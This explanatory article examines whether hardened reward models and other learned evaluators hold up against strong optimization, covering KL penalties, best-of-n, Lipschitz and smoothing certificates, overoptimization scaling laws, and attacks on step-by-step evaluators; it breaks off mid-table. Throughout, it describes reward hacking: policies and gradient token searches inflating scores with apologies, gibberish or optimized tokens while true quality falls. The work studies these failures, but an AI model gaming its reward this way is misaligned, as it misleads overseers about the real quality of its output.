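# Whether locally robust evaluators can withstand unbounded optimization pressure

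## The evaluator, the optimizer and the question

In machine learning, an evaluator is a learned model that scores outputs, and an optimizer tries to raise that score. The best-known evaluators are reward models, which score chatbots' answers. Critics, which estimate how well a game-playing agent or a robot is doing, and image classifiers can also serve as evaluators. Developers use evaluators when people can recognise a good output but can't write down what makes it good. An evaluator only approximates the quality it is meant to measure, and an optimizer will raise the score by any means that works.

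Researchers have found ways to harden evaluators, which means training them so that their scores are harder to inflate. Most of this protection is local, meaning that small changes to familiar inputs no longer move the score much, but a strong optimizer may make large changes. AI safety researchers do not yet know whether a locally robust evaluator can hold up against an optimizer with no limits, or whether hardening must be paired with a limit on the optimizer.

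For example, a company building a chatbot starts with a language model that already answers questions passably. This model is the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are whole answers. Workers read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the company uses many such choices to train a reward model that gives each answer a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the model predicts an 88% chance that a person prefers A. Only differences between scores matter, and scores have no upper limit.

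The true reward is the value that the score should track: how good the answer really is for the person who asked. Nobody observes it directly, so experiments often replace it with a stronger model, the gold reward. The error is the evaluator's score minus the true reward for the same input, so that

score = true reward + error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the score in the same way and trace the error to insufficient data and human biases, among other causes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a mundane error, in which a reward model came to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Training then filled the policy's answers with apologies until the run collapsed.

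Suppose that one in a hundred of the base policy's answers is an empty apology. Ordinary answers have a true reward of 0 and a score of 0. An apology has a true reward of −1, because it helps nobody, but a score of +1, so the evaluator's error on it is 2.

### Two routes to a high score

The evaluator is a neural network, so anyone who has its weights can compute the gradient, which is how the score changes with each part of the input, and repeatedly adjust the input to raise the score. This works directly on images because pixel values vary continuously. Text is made of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so the gradient can only indicate which token swaps might raise the score. The search tries those swaps and keeps the best. Kwa and colleagues ran this kind of search against Starling 7B-alpha, a publicly available reward model, on sequences of 133 tokens.

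The other route is reinforcement learning. The policy writes several answers, the evaluator scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This requires only the scores, not access to the evaluator's internals. Because training can reinforce only answers the policy produces, it is limited, at least at first, to text the base policy might plausibly write. Gradient search has no such limit and can end on a string that no person or chatbot would produce.

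For this reason, earlier work on image generators hypothesized that methods with direct access to reward gradients exploit the evaluator more readily, according to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In that study's own experiments, reinforcement learning also produced unrealistic, artifact-heavy images with high scores across a wide range of reward settings. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests both approaches against evaluators that score reasoning step by step, and finds weaknesses under each.

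### Measuring the pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects outputs for a high score. It has three common measures, which can give very different values for the same output.

One measure is the distance moved in input space, such as how far the pixels have shifted from a starting image or how many tokens have changed. Local robustness guarantees use this measure, often through a Lipschitz constant, the largest change in score per unit of distance.

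Another is KL divergence, which compares whole distributions rather than single inputs. Write π for the optimized policy and π₀ for the base policy. Then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all answers y. In words: draw an answer from the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A chatbot that used to apologise 1% of the time and now does so half the time has moved 1.6 nats, if nothing else about it has changed. One that always apologises has moved log 100, or 4.6 nats. Because KL is an average, a policy can behave very strangely on rare occasions at little cost, which becomes important if the errors are heavy-tailed (if extreme values fade more slowly than any exponential).

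The gradient search on Starling shows how much these two measures can differ. The highest-scoring string it found is at most 133 token swaps away from any ordinary answer of the same length. Yet Llama 2-chat, the base policy, assigns it a log-probability of about −1,340. Kwa and colleagues calculate that a policy using the string once in a hundred answers would be 13.35 nats from the base policy and would gain roughly 0.02 in average score.

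The remaining measure is the number of candidates in best-of-n, which draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. No training takes place, but the procedure still amounts to a new policy with a divergence of its own. To find it, rank all answers by score and let u be an answer's percentile under the base policy, from 0 to 1. The best of n draws lands at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so an answer there has become n·u^(n−1) times likelier. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

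log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 3.6 nats for n = 100 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 candidates, and each extra nat requires nearly three times as many.

Much of the literature treats this expression as the exact divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound, and a close one when the base policy rarely gives the same answer twice. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million, the gap at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. The bound can be far off when there are few distinct answers. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely answers, one of them preferred. The divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The apologising chatbot falls in between. Best-of-100 returns an apology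 if any of the hundred draws is one, which happens 63% of the time, and the divergence is 2.3 nats rather than the 3.6 given by the expression.

"Unbounded" therefore means something slightly different for each measure. For distance, it means that the search may end at any input. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and if each runs from 0 to 1, two images can be 388 units apart, so a guarantee with a radius of 1 or 3 covers only images very close to the starting one. For KL divergence, it means that the designer neither penalizes nor caps the divergence, so the policy may collapse onto the single highest-scoring answer. The resulting divergence is finite, since it equals the logarithm of one over that answer's base probability, but it can be very large. A policy that always returned the Starling string would have a divergence of about 1,340 nats. For best-of-n,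 it means that n grows without limit, which leads to the highest-scoring answer the base policy could ever give. That limit is out of reach in practice, since finding the Starling string by chance would take roughly 10^582 draws.

### The price of divergence

The standard way to restrain a policy during training is a KL penalty, a cost subtracted for each nat of divergence from the base policy. The policy then maximises

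E[score] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β is the price of a nat. Some developers fix a KL budget instead and adjust β during training to stay near it. The problem has an exact solution, the base policy reweighted by the exponential of the score:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( score(y)/β ) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines, and Lambert gives a version of it. Expand KL(π‖π*) using the formula for π*, and it comes to KL(π‖π₀) − E[score]/β + log Z. Multiply by −β and rearrange, and the objective turns out to equal β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its largest, zero, only when π equals π*. The same exponential form is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. Control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers on language models, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026)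 recounts, largely rediscovered it.

The formula shows what a low price does to the chatbot with the faulty reward model.

| β | Share of answers that are apologies | KL from base policy (nats) | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 1% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
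| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The policy changes little until β falls below 0.5, and then it degrades quickly. The arithmetic behind this is general. Since the score is the true reward plus the error, exp(score/β) is exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β). The optimizer therefore amplifies the error in the same way as the true reward and cannot distinguish the two.

### The argument against relying on hardening

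The pessimistic case runs through four premises, the last of which rests on the other three.

1. An evaluator's guarantees hold only near its training data.
2. A strong optimizer leaves that region.
3. Outside it the evaluator's errors can be large, and the optimizer selects for them.
4. Hardening therefore fails without a limit on the optimizer.

Few people dispute that the guarantees are local, though they differ over how far "near" can be made to stretch.

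Sources disagree more about whether strong optimizers leave the region. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that optimization drives policies into parts of the output space that the evaluator's training data barely covered. Lambert collects evidence to the contrary. Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own samples, which keeps each update close to what the policy already does, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in 2026 that among the many policies that solve a new task, it tends to find those closest to the starting model in KL. But they compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates a fixed set of examples and can move a model a long way, so the result does not establish that reinforcement learning stays close in absolute terms. Staying close to the base policy also does not guarantee staying close to the evaluator's training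 data. Lambert considers over-optimization unavoidable when the reward is a learned model.

The evidence on the size of the errors is mixed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical training run in which the evaluator's score climbed to 72% while the gold score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. But selecting for error does not by itself make the true reward fall. If true reward and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward, however hard the optimizer pushes. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, lowering β towards zero raises the true reward without limit. The scores of the reward models they measured looked mostly light-tailed. However, their theorem depends heavily on independence, which they think real reward models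 probably violate. The apology example does violate it, since the answers with the large error are also the bad ones.

The reweighting formula lends some support to the step from these premises to the conclusion, because only the ratio of score to β matters. Suppose hardening halves the apology's lead over an ordinary answer, from 1 point to 0.5. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 then brings back the same policy, with 99.6% apologies. Making an error smaller only raises the pressure needed to exploit it. But if hardening puts the apology below the ordinary answer, no value of β brings the apologies back, and more pressure makes the chatbot better. The conclusion therefore depends on whether hardening can get the ranking right everywhere the optimizer can reach. Some alignment researchers think that no evaluator will ever do this, and that searching for whatever scores highest is the wrong design.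 Others point to image generation, where guidance (steering a generator with a classifier's gradient) works well when the classifier is robust, or propose retraining the evaluator on each fault as the optimizer finds it.

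## What a local robustness guarantee covers and where it ends

Researchers usually express a robustness guarantee through a Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

for every pair of inputs x and y, where d measures the distance between them. The constant is global if the inequality holds for all pairs, and local if it holds only for pairs inside some region. The function x² shows the difference. Between −3 and 3 its slope never exceeds 6, so 6 is a local constant there, but no number works globally because the slope keeps growing.

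Transformers, the networks behind most reward models, have a similar problem. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention, the operation through which a transformer relates tokens to one another, has no global constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that this matters little in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite. The constant may still be enormous. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a language model of 145 million parameters, trained to keep its constant below 10, reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required raising the limit to 10^264. The true constant may be far smaller than that limit, but computing it exactly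 is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so no efficient method is known.

### The distance bound

Suppose that the evaluator's error is at most ε on familiar inputs, that the evaluator has Lipschitz constant L1, and that the true reward has constant L2. Take a new input y at distance r from a familiar input x. Moving from x to y changes the score by at most L1·r and the true reward by at most L2·r. In the worst case the two move in opposite directions, so

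|error at y| ≤ ε + (L1 + L2) · r.

With ε = 0.1 and L1 + L2 = 2, the error is at most 1.1 at distance 0.5 and at most 200.1 at distance 100. In the apologising chatbot example, a useless answer was only 1 point worse than an ordinary one, so even an error of 1.1 is enough to hide the difference. A distance of 100 is realistic, since two images of ordinary size can be 388 units apart. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (2024) proves a related bound for a class of neural networks that approximate a function inside a cube. Outside the cube, the error it allows grows with distance, at a rate that depends on the smoothness of both the function and the network.

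Hardening can reduce L1 but not L2, which is a property of the task. If L2 is 1, an evaluator that gives every input the same score has L1 = 0 and can still be wrong by 100.1 at distance 100. The bound also applies only if L1 limits the evaluator's slope all the way from x to y. Suppose hardening has brought the slope down to 1 within a radius of 0.5, but the slope can reach 50 beyond it. With L2 = 1, the limit on the error at distance 100 is then 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 + 51 × 99.5, or about 5,076, compared with 200.1 if the slope stayed at or below 1 the whole way.

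The bound can never certify an improvement over x. Suppose the optimizer finds an output y with a high score. Subtracting the largest possible error guarantees a true reward of at least score(y) − ε − (L1 + L2)·r. But score(y) can't exceed the true reward of x plus ε + L1·r, so the guarantee is never better than the true reward of x minus L2·r. That much follows from the smoothness of the true reward alone, without an evaluator. Smoothness therefore limits how much worse y can be than x, but any reason to think that a high score marks a better output has to come from somewhere else. Smoothness also doesn't keep r small, which is why some bounds combine it with a KL budget.

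### What hardening establishes within its radius

In adversarial training, each step starts from a training input and uses gradients to search within a small, set radius for the change that most damages the model's prediction. The model then trains on the altered input with the original label.

This gives evidence of robustness within the radius, but no proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that one can say only that a specific attack failed to find a damaging change. Stronger attacks later broke many other defences that had looked sound. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Keeping the original label also assumes that the right answer doesn't change anywhere within the radius. That assumption is safe for a photograph of a dog with slightly altered pixels, but much less safe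 for a slightly altered computer program.

A certificate is a proof that no change within some radius can alter the prediction. The simplest one uses a Lipschitz constant. If a classifier's top class leads the runner-up by 3 points, and that lead can shrink by at most 2 points per unit of distance, no change shorter than 1.5 can alter the prediction. Cohen and colleagues observe that global constants give very loose certificates for expressive networks, while local constants are intractable to compute in general. Some researchers instead design networks whose constant is 1 by construction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

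Randomized smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analysed, works for any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the top class on a noisy copy. When there are only two classes, the smoothed answer cannot change within the radius

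R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

To see why, consider the most fragile classifier that still gives the top class on 99% of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues show that its decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the direction of the attack. Moving the input 1 unit, or two standard deviations of the noise, toward that boundary cuts the 99% to 63%. At 1.16 units the share falls to 50%, and the smoothed answer may flip. Every other classifier that starts from 99% does at least as well. The same reasoning covers scores. If the smoothed score runs from 0 to 1, applying Φ⁻¹ to it gives a function with a global Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, which is 2 here, so a lead of 2.33 shrinks by at most 2 per unit and lasts for at least 1.16 units.

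R is also the largest radius that the 99% alone can certify. For any larger change, some classifier with the same 99% would give a different smoothed answer, so the certificate guarantees nothing beyond R.

### Why certified radii stay small

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. A radius of 1 allows a thousand pixel values to change by 8 steps out of 255 each. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which destroys detail in the image. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% with a noise level of σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

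Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified, because the method can't compute p exactly and has to estimate it from noisy copies. Even for a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, and so can't be fooled at any distance, certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes roughly 100,000 copies. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time.

The deeper difficulty is the number of dimensions. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, because every coordinate contributes a little. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) compares that length with the radius of the resulting guarantee, which is about 4σ at best. For an image with 150,528 values, √d is about 388. With σ = 0.5, the classifier must recognise images that noise has moved by about 194 units, but the guarantee covers a radius of at most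 about 2.

Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help much. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates a 2021 result by Wu and colleagues that, for a wide class of symmetric noise distributions, the radius is at most about 5/√d times the length of the noise, or 1.3% for the same image. The guarantee is weaker still if distance means the largest change to any single pixel. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) showed that the certifiable radius then shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, the radius of 1.16 allows each to change by 0.003, less than one step out of 255.

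Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a larger image of the same scene remains recognisable under more noise, so the noise level σ and the certified radius can both grow with resolution. But certified radii have not grown much since. Hu and colleagues report their largest gain, up to 8% over earlier networks with Lipschitz constant 1, at a radius of 1.

### What networks do far from their data

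The evaluator still returns a score outside the certified region. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from these units is piecewise linear, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions and its output is linear on each. Along any straight line from the origin, the input eventually enters an unbounded region and stays there, so the output changes at a constant rate from then on.

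Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the outputs of trained networks become nearly linear almost immediately outside the range of the training data. Straight lines fitted to the outputs just beyond that range explained over 99% of the variation. Their theory, which covers very wide two-layer networks, gives the rate at which the outputs become linear and shows that the network extrapolates correctly if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin.

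Few true rewards are linear. Suppose longer answers are better up to 800 words and worse after that, but the training data stop at 500. A linear continuation keeps rewarding length indefinitely. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a simpler curve, x², with training data between −3 and 3. A ReLU network continues at a slope of about 6, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 where the answer is 36. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers only ReLU, and many transformers use a smoother relative called GELU. In the same test, 14 of 15 GELU networks grew without limit on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side. One of them returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

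Far from the training data, ReLU classifiers become confident as well as wrong. A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Far enough along a ray, each score changes linearly, so the gap between the score with the largest slope and the rest keeps widening, and the top probability tends to 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They also multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by a growing factor until the classifier assigned 99.9% probability to some class.

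They also tried to fix the problem with training that penalised the classifier's confidence on noise images and on whichever image within 0.3 per pixel of each one made it most confident. The table gives the median factor before and after this training. Most of the multiplied images have impossible pixel values, so the last two columns show how often the classifier was over 95% confident after the values were clipped to the valid range.

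| Training images | Factor, ordinary | Factor, hardened | Overconfident on valid images, ordinary | Overconfident on valid images, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 3 × 10^15 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| Small photos, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Small photos, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

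In unbounded space the hardening only delayed the failure, and for CIFAR-100 it didn't delay it at all. On valid images it worked well for three of the four datasets, but those images came from the kind of noise that Hein and colleagues had trained against, and an optimizer won't necessarily search there.

In a later paper, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks with high-dimensional inputs on eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions and product reviews. As the inputs grew less familiar, the outputs usually drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its built-in constants determined the output. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the architecture. Probabilities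 cannot exceed 1 and normalization layers limit the signal, but a plain network with an unrestricted numerical output has neither limit.

Kang and colleagues describe a pattern in which a model's output moves toward a constant on unusual inputs. An evaluator that always followed this pattern would give strange outputs an average score, so an optimizer would gain nothing by producing them. But optimizers search for exceptions, and Kang and colleagues found some. Adversarial inputs, made by following the classifier's gradient, produced stronger internal signals than ordinary images and outputs further from the constant. In a model that guessed people's ages from photographs, adding speckled noise raised the predicted age, possibly because the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

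Architecture can at least stop scores from growing without limit. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one layer normalization, a step that rescales a layer's signals to a standard size, keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network within a finite bound, however far the input is from the training data. The outputs of small networks also levelled off in their experiments. The bound grows with the size of the training set, so it may be loose. It also depends on ordinary training, since they show that no bound covers every set of weights that fits the data equally well. For classifiers, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates the real ones far from the data. Either method bounds the score, but an optimizer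 will still search for the input that scores closest to the bound, and the proofs don't guarantee that this input is good.

These results concern inputs that vary continuously. Text can't be scaled up like a number, so for chatbots the evidence has to come from unusual text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that one set of reward models picked the better answer 72.3% of the time when both the prompts and the answers resembled the training data, and that accuracy was highly sensitive to changes in the answers. On multiplications of large random numbers, which the training data were unlikely to contain, scores varied much more than on familiar material. This extra variation matters because an optimizer selects the answers with the highest scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as reliable only on typical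 answers from the base policy.

An evaluator doesn't necessarily fail outside its certified region. Image generation shows that a classifier hardened at radius 0.5 can work well far beyond that radius, but the guarantee can't explain why it does.

### When distance is the wrong measure

Even a large radius may cover the wrong changes. A radius of one word around "This drug is safe for children" includes its opposite, "This drug is unsafe for children," but excludes the paraphrase "Children can take this medicine without risk."

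Two plans for the same task can also differ too much for one local guarantee to cover both. A chatbot that has to make a failing software test pass could repair the program or rewrite the test. The two answers may share almost no lines, so a guarantee around one gives no information about the other. Reward models have trouble with changes of this sort. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes work in which swapping the order of candidate answers, or inserting phrases that imitate social consensus or careful reasoning, raised scores. Swapping the order moves nearly every token without changing the quality of any answer.

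Developers could instead measure distance between a language model's numerical representations of texts, where paraphrases tend to be close together. The guarantee would then depend on the model placing texts of equal quality near one another, and the model is itself a learned approximation with errors that an optimizer could find.

### Changing slowly and being right

People who call an evaluator robust may mean that its score changes slowly, that it is right near familiar inputs, or that it is right everywhere.

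The easiest property to guarantee is that an evaluator's score changes slowly as its input changes. Randomized smoothing guarantees this across the whole input space, and an evaluator that gives every input the same score satisfies it perfectly. Being right near familiar inputs also requires labels. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of test images at radius 1, counting only images for which the answer was both correct and provably stable, and they could check correctness only because people had labelled the images. Against an optimizer with no limits, the evaluator has to be right everywhere the optimizer can go. No certificate described here covers all those inputs, because each starts from an input whose correct answer somebody already knows.

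On some tasks, requiring an evaluator to change slowly makes it less accurate. Suppose a program's true reward is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Replacing "<" with "<=" in a loop can make the program read past the end of a list and crash. When the true reward jumps like this between inputs that can be arbitrarily close, it has no finite L2, and the distance bound allows unlimited error at any distance above zero. In text, the smallest step is one token, so L2 is 1 per token and the bound allows an error of more than 1 after a single swap, which is enough to give a program that crashes the score of one that works.

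A smoother evaluator makes this worse. Suppose its score can change by at most 0.01 per token and it gives the working program 0.95. It must then give the broken one at least 0.94. More generally, the true rewards differ by 1 and the scores by at most 0.01, so the two errors add up to at least 0.99 and one of them is at least 0.495, however much data the developers collect. To keep both errors to 0.1 or less, the score would have to change by at least 0.8 in response to that one token. Hardening that trains the evaluator to treat nearby inputs as equally good removes this sensitivity.

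## What strong optimization does to a fixed evaluator

Researchers test how much pressure an evaluator can withstand by training it, freezing it, and optimizing against it with increasing pressure while they track the true reward. The true reward is difficult to track because paying people to judge every output at every level of pressure would cost too much. Most studies therefore use a substitute, which limits what each study can show.

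### Rise, peak and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better. They trained evaluators of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each evaluator, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

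Under both methods the evaluator's score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's gold reward to zero. The curves that fitted the data were

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β·log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the evaluator. Broadly, α sets how fast the reward rises and β how soon it turns down.

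For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward returns to zero at e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak. Beyond that point, the optimized policy is worse than the model it started from, and the gold reward keeps falling without limit under both formulas.

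Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need very different amounts of optimization to lose the whole gain. If best-of-n peaks at 5 nats, which takes about 400 candidates, its gain disappears at 20 nats, which takes about 1.3 billion. Reinforcement learning can diverge further from the initial policy because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Without a penalty to limit it, this divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If that pattern holds, a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

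Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, about 6 nats, before running the experiment with 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the result well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure, since it has an infinite slope at d = 0 and so can't be right for very small changes.

Normally distributed errors that were independent of the gold reward would never have caused it to fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must have caused the fall. They mainly blame answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data, where its score tracks the gold reward less closely.

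Larger evaluators held up better. As the number of parameters grew, β shrank smoothly and the gold reward reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, although evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between score and gold reward was about the same. This is mildly reassuring about more capable policies, but the evidence covers only two sizes of a 2022 model.

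### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with KL penalties of several strengths. When they plotted gold reward against divergence, the runs followed a single curve. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve, as stopping training there would have done.

The penalty raised the evaluator's score at a given divergence, as the reweighting formula predicts. But the gold reward did not measurably improve, so the gap between the two widened. A developer can use the penalty to stop near the peak, but has to find the peak by other means.

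Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The algorithm they used, PPO, also limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy. This limit appeared to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it again. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the gold reward or the evaluator's score. When the gold reward was plotted against the evaluator's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

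The same shape appears without a separate evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy directly on pairs of answers, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure. The formula from reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence.

### How much pressure extra data buys

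Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and tested it with newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

Their theory treats the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with spread σ. If the policy has a KL budget of K nats and the evaluator's developers have collected M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

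σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Two separate limits produce this formula. Moving K nats away from a base policy that has no information about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). The data impose the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and every answer outside them is average as far as anyone can tell. The best that any policy can do is choose the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N).

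Once K passes roughly log(pM), further divergence no longer raises the bound, and ten times as many comparisons increase that threshold by only 2.3 nats. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the bound only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Although the bound levels off, a real evaluator's errors can push the true reward back down.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n at increasing n, and recorded the highest gold reward for each evaluator. For the smallest evaluators, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the two curves can't be distinguished on these runs. √log M fitted better for the larger evaluators. The results held, with slightly looser fits, when random noise reversed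 a third of the labels.

They located each peak with the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have, so their curve shows what perfect stopping would achieve. They also didn't train a policy. The strongest optimization they tested was selecting among 8,192 answers, which diverges from the base policy by about 8 nats.

### When the yardstick is also a model

A gold-reward experiment measures an evaluator's error by subtracting a gold model's reward from the evaluator's score, so any error the two models share cancels out. If both overrate long answers by half a point, the experiment does not detect that bias. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to people. They also note that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

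In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with an evaluator score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 but had a gold reward of −0.34. This is ordinary over-optimization, and the gold reward makes it visible. But best-of-30,000 returned a sentence describing potholes as a structural vulnerability, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Anyone who knows the riddle would disagree with the gold model here, because the answer is a sponge.

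The gold model is also a neural network trained on ordinary answers, so it is most trustworthy when the policy stays close to those answers, as it does in best-of-n with a few thousand candidates. When the policy moves far from them, the gold model is extrapolating too. The design is therefore strongest at moderate optimization pressure and weakest at the extreme pressure that matters for the question about unlimited optimizers.

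### Three levels of pressure on step-by-step evaluators

*Reward Under Attack* needs no gold model because its problems come from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers a program can check. The evaluators are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. For the Skywork family, a solution's overall score is the score of its last step, which estimates the chance of success. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained to find the first mistake, the overall score is the lowest step score.

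In the mildest test, which involves no optimization, scores appeared stable under small harmless changes but also fell little after many harmful ones. Rewording a solution or changing its length moved the scores by 0.04 or less on average. Planting a false assumption in the reasoning cut the Qwen score by 0.78 but the score of the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen score by only 0.07 and the Skywork score by only 0.20.

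The next test uses gradients to search for a short sequence of tokens that raises the score of flawed solutions when added to them. The last test trains a 1.5-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning, with the evaluator's score as its only reward. The scores for flawed solutions in the table come from problems not used in the token search.

| Evaluator | Flawed solutions | Flawed solutions plus 100 optimized tokens | Score reached by reinforcement learning | Correct answers during that training |
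|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.92 | above 0.8 | 3–4% at best |
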